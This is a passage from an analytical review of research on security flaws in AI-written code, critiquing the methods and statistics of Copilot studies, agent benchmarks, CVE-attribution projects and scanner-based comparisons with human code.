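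| Part of the study | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 weaknesses | 1,084 | 44.0% |
| Variations on one SQL injection task | 407 | 37.4% |
| Hardware designs in the language Verilog | 198 | 28.3% |
| Total | 1,689 | about 40% |

The 40% figure, widely quoted as a measure of the security of AI-written code, comes from tasks that each invited a particular mistake. Most programming tasks do not, so the figure does not measure the share of Copilot's everyday output that was vulnerable. No people attempted the same tasks for comparison.

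Pearce and colleagues used CVE data to choose which weaknesses to test, but they did not weight the results by it. They gave password storage and out-of-bounds write three tasks each, although out-of-bounds write had 13 times as many CVEs. Copilot's failure rates did not follow the CVE counts either. It wrote vulnerable code in 35% of the programs for out-of-bounds write, which ranked first, and in 88% of those for null pointer dereference, which ranked fifteenth with 404 CVEs. To estimate a vulnerability rate from these results, a researcher would also need to know how often programmers face each kind of task.

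The choice of weaknesses also goes out of date quickly. The top four in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) are cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorisation. Pearce and colleagues had left out the last two because their method could not test them. The scoring formula has not changed, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), but the 2025 list no longer merges narrower labels into broader ones, which may explain some of the changes between years.

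### Was Copilot worse at C than at Python?

In the Top 25 tasks, 50.3% of the C programs and 38.4% of the Python programs were vulnerable. But the tasks covered different weaknesses in each language. For instance, all the tasks on memory errors were in C, and all those on SQL injection were in Python. Only five weakness classes had tasks in both languages, and the gap between C and Python is larger when the results for those five are combined.

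| Weakness | Vulnerable in C | Vulnerable in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 8 of 24 | 4 of 39 |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 13 of 22 | 1 of 43 |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 40 of 43 | 15 of 23 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 17 of 18 | 12 of 30 |
| Incorrect permissions (CWE-732) | 9 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| All five | 87 of 147 (59%) | 35 of 145 (24%) |

C does worse than Python in four of the five classes, so the choice of weaknesses does not explain its higher overall figure, but differences between the tasks might. For improper input validation, the Python tasks involved checking that a web address belonged to a particular site, while the C task involved calculating the value of a share sale. A proper test would set the same task in both languages.

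### A newer Copilot on the same Python tasks

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (2023), Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues repeated the Python tasks with a newer Copilot and reported that the share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The starting figure should be 38.35%. The whole difference comes from one task on hard-coded passwords, for which they list the original result as 1 vulnerable program out of 22, while Pearce and colleagues reported 11 out of 21.

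Much of the improvement comes from a change in what counted as vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if it protected stored passwords with a weak method such as MD5, and 40 of their 61 password-storage programs were vulnerable. Majdinasab and colleagues ignored the strength of the method. In the first of the three password-storage tasks, Pearce and colleagues found 18 of 20 programs vulnerable, while Majdinasab and colleagues found none of 10.

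In the ten classes other than password storage and incorrect permissions, the share of programs that were vulnerable fell from 35.2% (176 of 500) to 32.3% (108 of 334), a difference that could easily be chance. The newer Copilot's mix of weaknesses changed much more than this overall rate. Hard-coded credentials fell from 23 of 65 programs to none of 47, while unsafe deserialisation rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57.

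Another of the 2021 results has held up better. In the SQL injection task, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable. When Pearce and colleagues added a safe database function to the file, none of the 18 programs were vulnerable, and when they added a vulnerable function, 17 of 18 were. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) finds that frontier agents still copy vulnerabilities from existing code, including in real C and C++ projects. Warnings in the prompt reduced the copying but did not prevent it. An assistant's weakness mix therefore depends partly on the human code around it, which makes it harder to tell whether a comparison is measuring the assistant's mistakes or those of the people who wrote that code.

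### Agents in the same position

Two later benchmarks also use vulnerabilities that people had already written, but they test agents that can edit a whole project. Both run the finished code, so they can classify the kind of output that Asare and colleagues had to label "something else".

For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 186 Python tasks from MoreFixes and a similar dataset. For each task, they removed a feature that people had first written with a vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, in 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. Telling it which weakness to avoid raised that to 15.1%. In one task, the agent wrote a password check that returned immediately for certain accounts, so an attacker could find out which usernames existed by timing the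 replies.

These figures do not mean that agents had become less secure than the old Copilot. The reference solutions averaged 175 lines, which leaves far more room for error than a single block, and the models date from 2025.

For *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the commit that first introduced each flaw. Asare and colleagues had used the file as it stood just before the fix, by which time people might have changed the code around the flaw. Chen and colleagues traced the repaired lines back to a likely commit, then ran an attack on the versions before and after it to confirm that only the later one was vulnerable. They started with 4,993 flaws and ended up with 105 tasks in C and C++. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 23.8%.

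Chen and colleagues present this as a fairer comparison between people and agents. The agent's starting point is closer to the programmer's, but the programmer still fails every task because each task is built from a vulnerability the programmer wrote.

Their results do allow a comparison of weakness mixes. Heap-based buffer overflow (CWE-122) makes up 46.7% of the tasks, and copying without checking the size (CWE-120) makes up 6.7%, a ratio of seven to one among the human mistakes. Agents repeated the flaw in about 10% of their attempts at CWE-122 tasks and 33% at CWE-120 tasks. Multiplying each share by its repeat rate gives a ratio of only about two to one among the agents' mistakes. There are seven CWE-120 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a baseline taken from the human mistakes would have predicted the agents' mix poorly.

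## CVEs traced back to AI-written code

Comparing scanner or test results for AI-written code with a CVE baseline mixes two kinds of evidence, because the baseline contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. One way to remove this mismatch is to divide the CVEs themselves into flaws written by AI and by people.

Suppose existing software contains 1,000 out-of-bounds reads, 200 in AI-written code and 800 in human-written code. If 3% of each group get a CVE, the records will include about 6 from AI-written code and 24 from human-written code. If only 1% do, the records will include about 2 and 8. The AI share is 20% either way, so the rate at which people find and report this class of flaw doesn't affect the share, as long as the rate is the same for AI and human code.

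That condition can fail because a flaw in a popular project is far more likely to get a CVE than the same flaw in an app that only its author uses. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that people control through chat apps, had 629 reviewed advisories on GitHub by September 2026, more than any other project. OpenClaw's developers reportedly had AI write much of the code.

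The comparison also requires knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code, which CVE records don't include. One research group tried to infer this from the code itself, and another looked for signatures that AI tools leave in commits.

### Guessing the author from the code

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to recent CVEs, each with the vulnerable code and its repaired version. To decide whether AI had written a piece of code, they combined five existing programs that were built to recognise AI-written prose. Each gives the code a score. If the most precise program is more than 90% confident, the detector labels the code as AI-written straight away. Otherwise it averages all five scores:

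combined score = (2 × score of the most precise program + scores of the other four) ÷ 6

Code with a combined score of 0.53 or more is labelled "AI". If the most precise program gives 0.6 and the others give 0.50 each, the combined score is 0.533 and the label is "AI". Lowering the others to 0.49 each brings the combined score to 0.527 and changes the label to "human".

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on equal numbers of AI-written and human-written files. It classified 71.8% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It recognised 72.2% of the AI-written files, and 71.6% of the files it labelled as AI were in fact AI-written. These figures imply that it missed about 28% of the AI-written files and mislabelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI.

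| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written files | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| Human-written files | 28.6% | 71.4% |

In the CVE data, the detector attributed less than 25% of the vulnerabilities to AI. But with these error rates, it should have attributed 28.6% of them to AI even if people had written every line. The usual correction for a test with known error rates makes the problem plain:

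true AI share = (labelled share − 28.6%) ÷ (72.2% − 28.6%)

Correcting a labelled share of 25% for the detector's error rate on the test files gives a true share of −8%, which is impossible. The detector's error rate must therefore be different on the CVE code, and without knowing that rate we can't tell how many of the flaws AI wrote.

The dates also cast doubt on the AI labels. Wang and colleagues report that AI introduced about 25% of vulnerabilities in early 2022. Copilot was still in limited preview then and ChatGPT did not exist, so most of those labels are probably wrong. In C, Java and similar languages, the share of files labelled as AI then fell to about 19% in early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out.

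### What else the detector could be recognising

All the human test files date from 2008 to 2010. Wang and colleagues chose this period to ensure that no AI model had written them, but it also makes the human code much older than the AI code. Python's f-strings (a short way to insert values into text) arrived in 2016, and JavaScript's arrow functions in 2015. A detector that only picked up on such newer features would seem good at recognising AI-written code.

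Other people had already built the five programs, so the programs were not trained on these files. Wang and colleagues used the files to choose which programs to keep and to measure how well the combination worked. The age gap could have influenced that choice, and it makes the measured error rates a poor guide to the detector's accuracy on modern human code. The human files can't include TypeScript, which first appeared in 2012, yet TypeScript has the highest share of files labelled as AI, at 45.43%.

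The AI and human test files also contain different kinds of programs. Web and application code makes up 56.0% of the AI files but only 26.4% of the human files. A rule that labelled all such code as AI and everything else as human would be right 64.8% of the time, only 7 points below the detector's 71.8%.

This matters because several of the study's findings are typical of web code. Of the flaws labelled as AI, 86.8% were open to attack over a network, compared with 80.8% of those labelled as human. Wang and colleagues conclude that AI-written flaws are more exposed to remote attackers. A detector that tends to mislabel web code as AI-written would produce the same difference.

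### The net impact score

For each language, Wang and colleagues subtracted the share of fixes labelled as AI from the share of vulnerable code labelled as AI. They call the result the AI net impact score.

| Language | Net impact score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| C# | +7.6 |
| PHP | +4.9 |
| C++ | +2.7 |
| C | +2.5 |
| Scala | +1.1 |
| Rust | +0.4 |

The scores are positive in every language, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that AI contributes more to introducing vulnerabilities than to fixing them. One advantage of subtraction is that the detector's errors cancel out if it mistakes the same share of human code for AI code before and after a fix.

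But a small difference between the detector's error rates on vulnerable code and on repairs would be enough to produce these scores. If the detector mistook 20% of human-written vulnerable C# code and 12.4% of human-written repairs for AI code, the score would be +7.6 even if AI had written none of it. Repairs often add checks and comments, so the detector could easily misclassify them at a different rate.

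It is also surprising that the scores are positive in every language. A fix is always newer than the flaw it repairs, and AI use has been growing, so one would expect AI to have written a larger share of the fixes than of the flaws. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they analyzed the data over time. AI's share of fixes was 3 to 5 percentage points above its share of introductions in 2022, and stayed higher for most of 2023. They don't explain how this fits with the positive scores.

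### Two misnamed weaknesses

Wang and colleagues also calculated the AI share for each type of weakness. It was highest for CWE-1236 (50.7%) and CWE-916 (43.1%). They call these "Use of Incorrectly Escaped Output" and "Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm", but MITRE's catalogue has different names for both IDs.

MITRE's *CWE-1236* is "Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File". CSV is a file format for tables, and spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with "=" as a formula. If a website lets customers type anything as their name and then exports the names to a CSV file, an attacker can enter a formula that runs when an employee opens the file.

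MITRE's name for CWE-916 is "Use of Password Hash With Insufficient Computational Effort". Websites normally store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. If the hashing method is fast, as MD5 is, an attacker who steals the hashes can test huge numbers of guesses. Wang and colleagues instead use the name of CWE-327, a broader class that covers all weak cryptography.

The correct names support a much narrower conclusion than a general weakness in cryptography or output handling. They also describe mistakes typical of applications, many of them websites, that have user accounts and export customer lists.

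Some of the high percentages could be due to chance, since the text does not give the number of cases behind them. If a weakness has ten cases and the detector has a 25% chance of labeling each one as AI, it will label at least five of them as AI about 8% of the time. Among 100 weaknesses of that size, about eight would have an AI share of 50% or more by chance.

### Comparing AI shares within a language

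The mix of languages could also raise a weakness's AI share. Backslash Security's *Use of Password Hash With Insufficient Computational Effort* reports that 40% of GitHub's advisories for CWE-916 are for Composer (PHP), 20% for npm and 13% for PyPI. If developers use AI more in PHP than in C, a weakness that is common in PHP will have a high AI share even if AI is no more prone to it than people are.

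In the invented example below, AI wrote 30% of the flaws in PHP and 10% of those in C.

| | PHP | C | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Weak password hashing | 27 of 90 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

With the languages combined, weak password hashing has an AI share of 28%, well above the average of 20%. Within each language, its AI share equals that language's average. If AI were especially prone to this mistake, the share would be above average within PHP too, perhaps 45 of the 90 cases instead of 27. The expected-count formula also shows no excess, since it predicts 90 × 30% + 10 × 10% = 28 AI cases, the number found.

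Wang and colleagues report AI's share of flaws by language and by weakness, but not by weakness within each language, so their results can't separate the two explanations. However, the language mix can't fully explain the figure for CWE-1236. AI's share was below 50% in every language, so if CWE-1236 were average within each language, its overall share would also be below 50%, but it is 50.7%. The part that the language mix doesn't explain could be due to chance, the detector's response to web code or a real tendency of AI models.

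### Following signatures in the commit history

Some AI tools mark their commits, for example by listing the tool as a co-author in the commit message. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* uses these marks to find CVEs caused by AI-written code.

By its own account, Vibe Security Radar first collects advisories from OSV, GitHub and NVD and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, to trace the repaired lines to the commit that probably introduced the flaw. If that commit has the signature of one of 40 AI tools, the program uses a language model to analyze the flaw from its fix and then assess whether the AI commit caused it.

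The last step matters because the most recent change to a line may have nothing to do with the flaw. For example, an AI tool might have reformatted a line that a person wrote years earlier. Flaws like Heartbleed, which was a missing bounds check, are harder to trace because git blame can only trace lines that exist. If the program misses these flaws more often than others, it will undercount both missing permission checks and missing bounds checks.

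An AI tool's signature in a commit is much stronger evidence than a guess from style, but it can still mislead. Segal and colleagues searched for AI signatures in the commits that fixed flaws and had to exclude 29 advisories because a person's name matched a tool's name. A signature also doesn't show how much of the commit the tool wrote.

### What the Radar has found

The Radar's monthly CVE count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* attributes 27 of the March CVEs to code written by Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin, and one each to Aether and Cursor.

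The dashboard's figures run to 24 March 2026, and a search in December found no later ones. They show 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities among 46,831 advisories, and 43 of the 78 are of high or critical severity. The program could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200. The 78 are therefore 0.7% of the flaws it could have linked to AI, and less than 0.2% of all the advisories.

Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories at the time. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that OpenClaw's developers relied heavily on AI but had removed most of the AI signatures, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

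OpenClaw is a weak basis for estimating the total. If AI wrote all 300 flaws, the Radar missed 14 out of every 15 there, but most projects may not remove signatures so thoroughly. Projects where developers mainly accept suggestions as they type, however, may never have had signatures to remove. Zhao's range is plausible, but no one can check it from the published figures.

### Why Claude Code comes first

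Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 CVEs traced to AI-written code in March, mostly because it is widely used and easy to identify. Zhao says that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's suggestions in the editor leave no trace. The count therefore doesn't show that Claude Code writes worse code than other tools.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) counted signed commits by eight agents between December 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code made 886,122 of them, about half. The comparison leaves out Copilot, whose agent made more commits than Claude Code in their previous count.

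Dividing CVEs by commits gives a very rough rate. In the Radar's March results, Claude Code has about three CVEs for every 100,000 commits in that period, and Devin has about two. But Devin's rate comes from only two CVEs in 98,493 commits, so the difference could easily be chance. Replit made 314,779 commits and had no CVEs in March. That may be because people use it largely for small apps that nobody else installs, and flaws in those apps rarely get a CVE.

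OpenAI's Codex also had none, though it was by far the most active agent in a separate count of pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject). When maintainers accept a pull request, they often combine its commits into one, which can erase the tool's signature. Khosravani and Mockus could identify Codex from commits in only 37 of the 84,704 projects where it had opened pull requests. The Radar tries to recover the original commits from GitHub, so it may do better, but it is still more likely to detect tools that sign their commits.

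Khosravani and Mockus also looked at ordinary bugs, most of them unrelated to security. When a person fixed a bug in a file, Claude Code had made the previous commit to that file only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This is evidence against Claude Code introducing far more bugs than people do. It isn't conclusive, because the measure leaves out bugs that Claude Code fixed, and Claude Code's commits mention bug fixes more often than people's do (55.4% against 41.8%).

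### The delay before anyone finds a flaw

CVEs are a slow way to measure the security of new code. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a GitHub report, found that a vulnerability typically goes unnoticed for 218 weeks, or just over four years. The report says this is probably an overestimate, because it counts from the earliest version that might be affected. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) found a median of 4.18 years between a vulnerability's introduction and its repair in three encryption libraries, and treats this as a lower bound because undiscovered flaws could be older.

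Claude Code's first signed commits date from March 2025, so most flaws disclosed in early 2026 were probably older than the tool. Zhao overlooks this when he argues that missing signatures must explain why only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities were traced to AI. He told The Register that Claude Code appears in more than 4% of public commits, and that AI-written code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than people's if AI had really caused so few vulnerabilities.

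A rough calculation gives a different result. If half of all flaws are disclosed within four years, at a steady rate, then about 16% of the flaws disclosed at any time would be less than a year old. If signed Claude Code commits made up 4% of the past year's code and were exactly as vulnerable as the rest, they would account for 4% of that 16%, or 0.64% of disclosed flaws. That is about 72 of the 11,200 advisories that the Radar could trace.

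The Radar found 78 CVEs across all tools. The close match is partly luck, since Claude Code's share was well below 4% for much of that year and people may find flaws faster in new projects than in old ones. But neither unusually safe AI code nor a large undercount is needed to explain a count this low. Many unsigned cases probably exist, but the 4% also excludes unsigned code.

Fixes don't have this delay, because a developer who repairs a flaw today uses today's tools. In data up to September 2026, Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories whose fixes directly credited an AI tool. That is nearly six times the number of flaws the Radar had traced to AI by March. The ratio is rough because the two projects cover different periods and sources, but it is the reverse of what Wang and colleagues' positive net impact scores suggest.

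### How the delay changes the weakness mix

People find some kinds of flaw sooner than others, so the first CVEs in new code are not a fair sample of its flaws. Suppose a program contains equal numbers of two kinds of flaw, and people find half of the first kind within one year and half of the second kind within four. The table shows how the mix of known flaws changes as the code ages.

| Age of code | First kind found | Second kind found | First kind's share of known flaws |
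|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 16% | 76% |
| 4 years | 94% | 50% | 65% |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 82% | 55% |

If AI wrote a one-year-old program and people wrote a ten-year-old one, the AI would seem much more prone to the kind of flaw that is found sooner, even if both programs contained the same mix of flaws. Using CVEs for both doesn't solve this problem unless the human-written code dates from the same months as the AI-written code.

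Matching by date would also help account for changes in how people search for flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is changing the types of flaw people find. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. Some of the Radar's growth between January and March may therefore come from more searching, although a doubling would explain only part of a nearly sixfold rise.

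### No weakness profile yet

The Radar's dashboard gives the language of each flaw but has no breakdown by CWE. Seven of the ten most recent entries are in TypeScript, and the other three are in JavaScript, Go and C/C++. Five of the seven TypeScript flaws are in OpenClaw, so a profile made from these entries would largely describe one project.

Several of the ten entries concern permissions. Versions of OpenClaw before 2026.2.22 checked senders against a list of approved users but didn't require the account ID to match, so an attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved ID. Another flaw let strangers give commands when the list of approved users was empty. In Wang and colleagues' results, by contrast, access control accounts for 9.6% of the leading AI-linked weaknesses, while input validation and encoding account for 62.7%. Ten entries are too few to show which mix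 is more typical of AI-written code.

Researchers could produce a CWE breakdown because Georgia Tech SSLab has published the code, which can run on one package ecosystem at a time. The results would still be imprecise. Even if all 78 flaws were in npm packages, the npm profile, excluding malicious packages, would predict about 11 path traversal cases, and chance alone could produce anywhere from 5 to 18.

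Finding a human group for comparison would be harder. Commits without a signature include plenty of AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that datasets of supposedly human pull requests have the same problem. Its classifier tells five agents apart with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.2%, but that is a different task from telling agents from people. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) address the latter task for commits without signatures in *Agent or Human?*. Zhao's team is also working on models that recognise AI code by its style. Those models would need testing on recent human code in the same languages and for the same kinds of program, or they could make the same errors as Wang and colleagues' detector.

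## Scanner alerts in AI-written and human-written code

A scanner such as CodeQL or Semgrep can check new code straight away, including code in small projects that nobody would otherwise inspect. Tracing CVEs back to AI-written code means waiting years for people to find the flaws. Some researchers have scanned human-written code with the same rules, which gives them a baseline that doesn't depend on CVE records.

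### AI-written files with no human comparison

Some programmers add a comment such as "written by ChatGPT" to code that came from an AI tool. For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for such comments in February 2024. They collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, about 95% of them credited to ChatGPT, and scanned them with CodeQL. The table shows how many of the files CodeQL could read had at least one finding with a CWE label.

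| Language | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 606 of 3,745 (16.2%) | 32 of 173 (18.5%) |
| JavaScript | 174 of 2,009 (8.7%) | 8 of 89 (9.0%) |
| TypeScript | 37 of 1,482 (2.5%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |

Schreiber and Tippe conclude that the language matters more than the tool. The Python and JavaScript rows support this, but Copilot's TypeScript figure comes from two files.

Their data also shows why a comparison between tools has to account for programming language. Overall, 11.3% of ChatGPT's files had a finding. At that rate, about 33 of Copilot's 290 files would have had one. The actual number was 42, or 1.28 times the expected count. But Copilot's files include a larger share of Python. Applying ChatGPT's rate for each language separately raises the expected count to 36 and lowers the ratio to 1.15, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

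The paper also reports lines of code per finding, where a higher number is better. Its published figures put Copilot ahead of ChatGPT in Python and TypeScript, and behind in JavaScript. Dividing the paper's line totals by its findings reverses the order in all three languages. Copilot's 38,697 lines of Python had 238 findings, or one every 163 lines, compared with one every 229 lines for ChatGPT. The published figure for Copilot is one every 1,739 lines. The published figures may average the files in some other way, but these numbers are not a reliable basis for choosing a tool.

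It is also uncertain how much of the code came from AI. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but the median distance from the comment to the first security-relevant finding was 43 lines, and a person could easily have written the code that far down.

### Why these alerts do not fit a CVE profile

Comparing these findings with the PyPI and npm profiles would not make up for the lack of human code, as the most common Python label shows. That label, CWE-563, means that a program stores a value in a variable and never uses it, and it accounts for 136 of Copilot's 238 Python findings. Other common labels are for code that can never run (CWE-561) and for detecting an error but doing nothing about it (CWE-390).

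An unused variable can be a sign of a mistake, for example if a programmer cleans up a user's input and then uses the original by accident. Usually it is just untidy code, which people don't request CVEs for. These findings appear because Schreiber and Tippe ran CodeQL's "security-and-quality" rules, which also check how easy code is to maintain.

Of the 77 CWE types found, 13 had no CVE in NVD, so their expected count is zero and their observed-to-expected ratio is undefined. The unused variables also distort the other ratios. If they make up 57% of the findings, the real security weaknesses make up only the remaining 43%, and most of them will look rarer than the baseline predicts.

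An analyst could remove the quality labels and keep only classes that appear in both sources. Coverage would still differ by language, because CodeQL has rules for 123 CWE types in Python and 170 in JavaScript and TypeScript. Even where a rule exists, the scanner may miss many examples of the class or flag code that isn't vulnerable.

In a larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits that carry the signature of an AI tool. They scanned each changed file before and after the commit and counted only new alerts on lines the commit had changed. They found 22,687 security alerts in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

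Of these alerts, 8,677, or 38%, came from a rule about path traversal in `path.join` and `path.resolve`, two JavaScript functions that build file paths. Path traversal makes up 13.9% of the npm profile and less of the PyPI profile, so the observed-to-expected ratio would be at least 2.7, based on thousands of cases. But this high ratio may reflect the rule more than the AI tools, because JavaScript programs call these functions all the time and the count includes risky patterns that no attacker can currently exploit.

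### Finding human code to match

If researchers scan human-written code with the same rules they use for AI-written code, alerts about unused variables and false alarms from over-cautious rules will affect both sets of results. But comparable human-written code is hard to find. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* makes such a comparison.

Mao and colleagues began with the same kind of comment search, but for 11 tools and for code up to the end of 2025. They applied Schreiber and Tippe's filters, which left 44,616 files. They then removed files whose comments concerned something else, such as a program that sends questions to ChatGPT, using fixed rules for the clear cases, a language model for most of the others and manual checks for the rest. This left 19,816 files, which suggests that the simpler search picks up a lot of code that AI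 did not write.

For each piece of AI code, they looked for a matching piece of human code as follows:

1. Work out which code the comment describes. A comment inside a function, or just above it, normally applies to that function. One at the top of a file applies to the whole file.
2. Go back to a time before the project's first commit with marked AI code, when unmarked AI code is also less likely.
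3. Within that time, choose a stable period. The project must already have at least 80% of its final size, and its size must vary by no more than 20% of that final size.
4. Search for code in the same language, starting in the same folder and moving outwards to nearby ones.
5. Choose code whose length is within 20% of the AI code's length. Very short functions get more leeway, and if nothing fits, take the closest.
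6. Keep up to two matches, and drop the AI code if there are none.

This left 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units, with 65,391 human ones to compare them with, and 7,471 AI-written files. (The paper lists 15,424 human files, which is more than two for each AI file, so one of those figures must be wrong.)

Matching each AI-written function with human code in the same language gives the two groups nearly the same language mix, so no calculation is needed to standardise for language. The human code also comes from the same project, so an AI-written function in a web shop is compared with human code from that shop. This largely controls for differences in application, which a PHP or Python profile cannot do.

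### Fewer alerts, but mostly fewer unused variables

The AI code had about a quarter fewer CodeQL alerts per thousand lines than the human code, but much of that gap has little to do with security. Unused variables and code that can never run make up 51.0% of the alerts in the human code and 44.6% of those in the AI code.

| Alerts per 1,000 lines | AI | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 | 3.52 |
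| Unused variables and dead code | 4.48 | 6.92 | 2.44 |
| Everything else | 5.56 | 6.64 | 1.08 |

Roughly 70% of the difference therefore comes from these two labels. This is plausible for established projects, where people often change a function and leave parts of the old version behind.

The high-risk alerts are more relevant to security. Across all languages combined, their rates were almost equal, at 0.514 per thousand lines in AI-written code and 0.52 in human-written code. But the AI-written code had more high-risk alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. TypeScript was about even.

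The mix of alerts also differs. AI code had a larger share of unhandled errors (CWE-248) and errors that the program detects but doesn't act on (CWE-390). Human code had a larger share of unreleased resources (CWE-772) and more hardcoded passwords and keys.

In the human-written code, 27.6% of lines also appeared more than once, compared with 14.3% in AI-written code. If a programmer copies a faulty function into ten files, the scanner may report the fault ten times. The alerts in human-written code therefore come from fewer separate mistakes than their number suggests.

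### The same function written by people and by models

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, published by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori in August 2025, instead compares human and AI solutions to the same task. The researchers collected functions that people had written for public GitHub projects, each with a short description of what it does, and had models write their own versions from the descriptions. The comparison covers 285,249 tasks in Python and 221,795 in Java. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, published by the same researchers in September 2026, added 280,518 C functions.

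The models were already old when the results came out. The ChatGPT code in Python and Java came from gpt-3.5-turbo in April 2023. For C, the researchers replaced that model with gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The other two models are DeepSeek-Coder, from 2023, and Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one security weakness.

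| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.55% | 3.00% | 8.90% |
| OpenAI model | 8.02% | 8.18% | 9.38% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.02% | 19.56% | 9.11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.72% | 6.14% | 6.72% |

DeepSeek-Coder's Java result is the most striking, and its share of answers with alerts would be even higher if invalid answers were excluded. About 15% of its Java answers were empty or not valid code, and Semgrep can't find a weakness in an empty answer. If none of those answers had an alert, 23% of the valid ones did.

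Sixty-two percent of DeepSeek-Coder's Java alerts are for writing sensitive information to a log (CWE-532) or leaving debugging code in place (CWE-489). Models often print messages to show what a function is doing, which is normal in a teaching example but unwise in a finished product. This habit does not explain the whole gap between AI-written and human-written code. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder still had 10.9 times as many of the alerts that Semgrep rates most serious as people did, ChatGPT had 7.3 times as many, and Qwen had 1.6 times as many.

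In Python, ChatGPT's biggest excess over human code was in OS command injection, with about six times as many alerts. Overall, ChatGPT's Python code had 1.6 times as many alerts as human code, but the ratio rises to 3.1 if failures to check for unusual conditions (CWE-754) are excluded. That class made up about half of all the alerts in human Python code, and Semgrep gives most of them its lowest severity.

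In C, by contrast, human code had more alerts than code from any of the models (58,061 against 48,222 for gpt-oss) and more of the most serious ones (13,565 against 5,941). Half of the alerts in human code were for copying data without checking its size (CWE-120). The models' code had fewer of these alerts, but DeepSeek-Coder and gpt-oss had roughly twice as many command injection alerts as human code and many more race condition alerts.

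### Where the two comparisons disagree

Both comparisons cover Python, Java and C, and their results are opposite in all three languages. The table shows whether AI-written or human-written code had more alerts. Counting only the most serious alerts, rather than all of them, doesn't change which had more.

| Language | Code from the same project (CodeQL) | Same function (Semgrep) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | People | All three models |
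| Java | People | All three models |
| C | AI | People |

The results for C disagree partly because they use different units. Mao and colleagues counted alerts per line, while the Semgrep figures are per function. The models wrote much shorter functions than people did. In C, gpt-oss's functions averaged 14.5 lines and people's averaged 26.4. Multiplying the average length by the number of functions gives an estimate of the total lines, and dividing the alerts by that total gives an approximate rate per line.

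| | Alerts per 100 functions: people | OpenAI model | Alerts per 1,000 lines: people | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 9.0 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 20.6 |
| Java | 5.3 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 15.0 |
| C | 20.7 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 11.8 |

AI-written C code had more alerts per line than human-written C code, which agrees with Mao and colleagues. The comparison is less clear for the most serious alerts in C. Per line, gpt-oss had somewhat fewer of these than people, Qwen had about the same, and DeepSeek-Coder had three times as many. In Python and Java, however, switching to alerts per line makes the disagreement with Mao and colleagues much larger.

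Counting alerts per function is fairer when a person and a model have the same task, but their functions may not do quite the same thing. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' code is shorter partly because it leaves out error handling and unusual cases. Nobody tested whether the functions worked.

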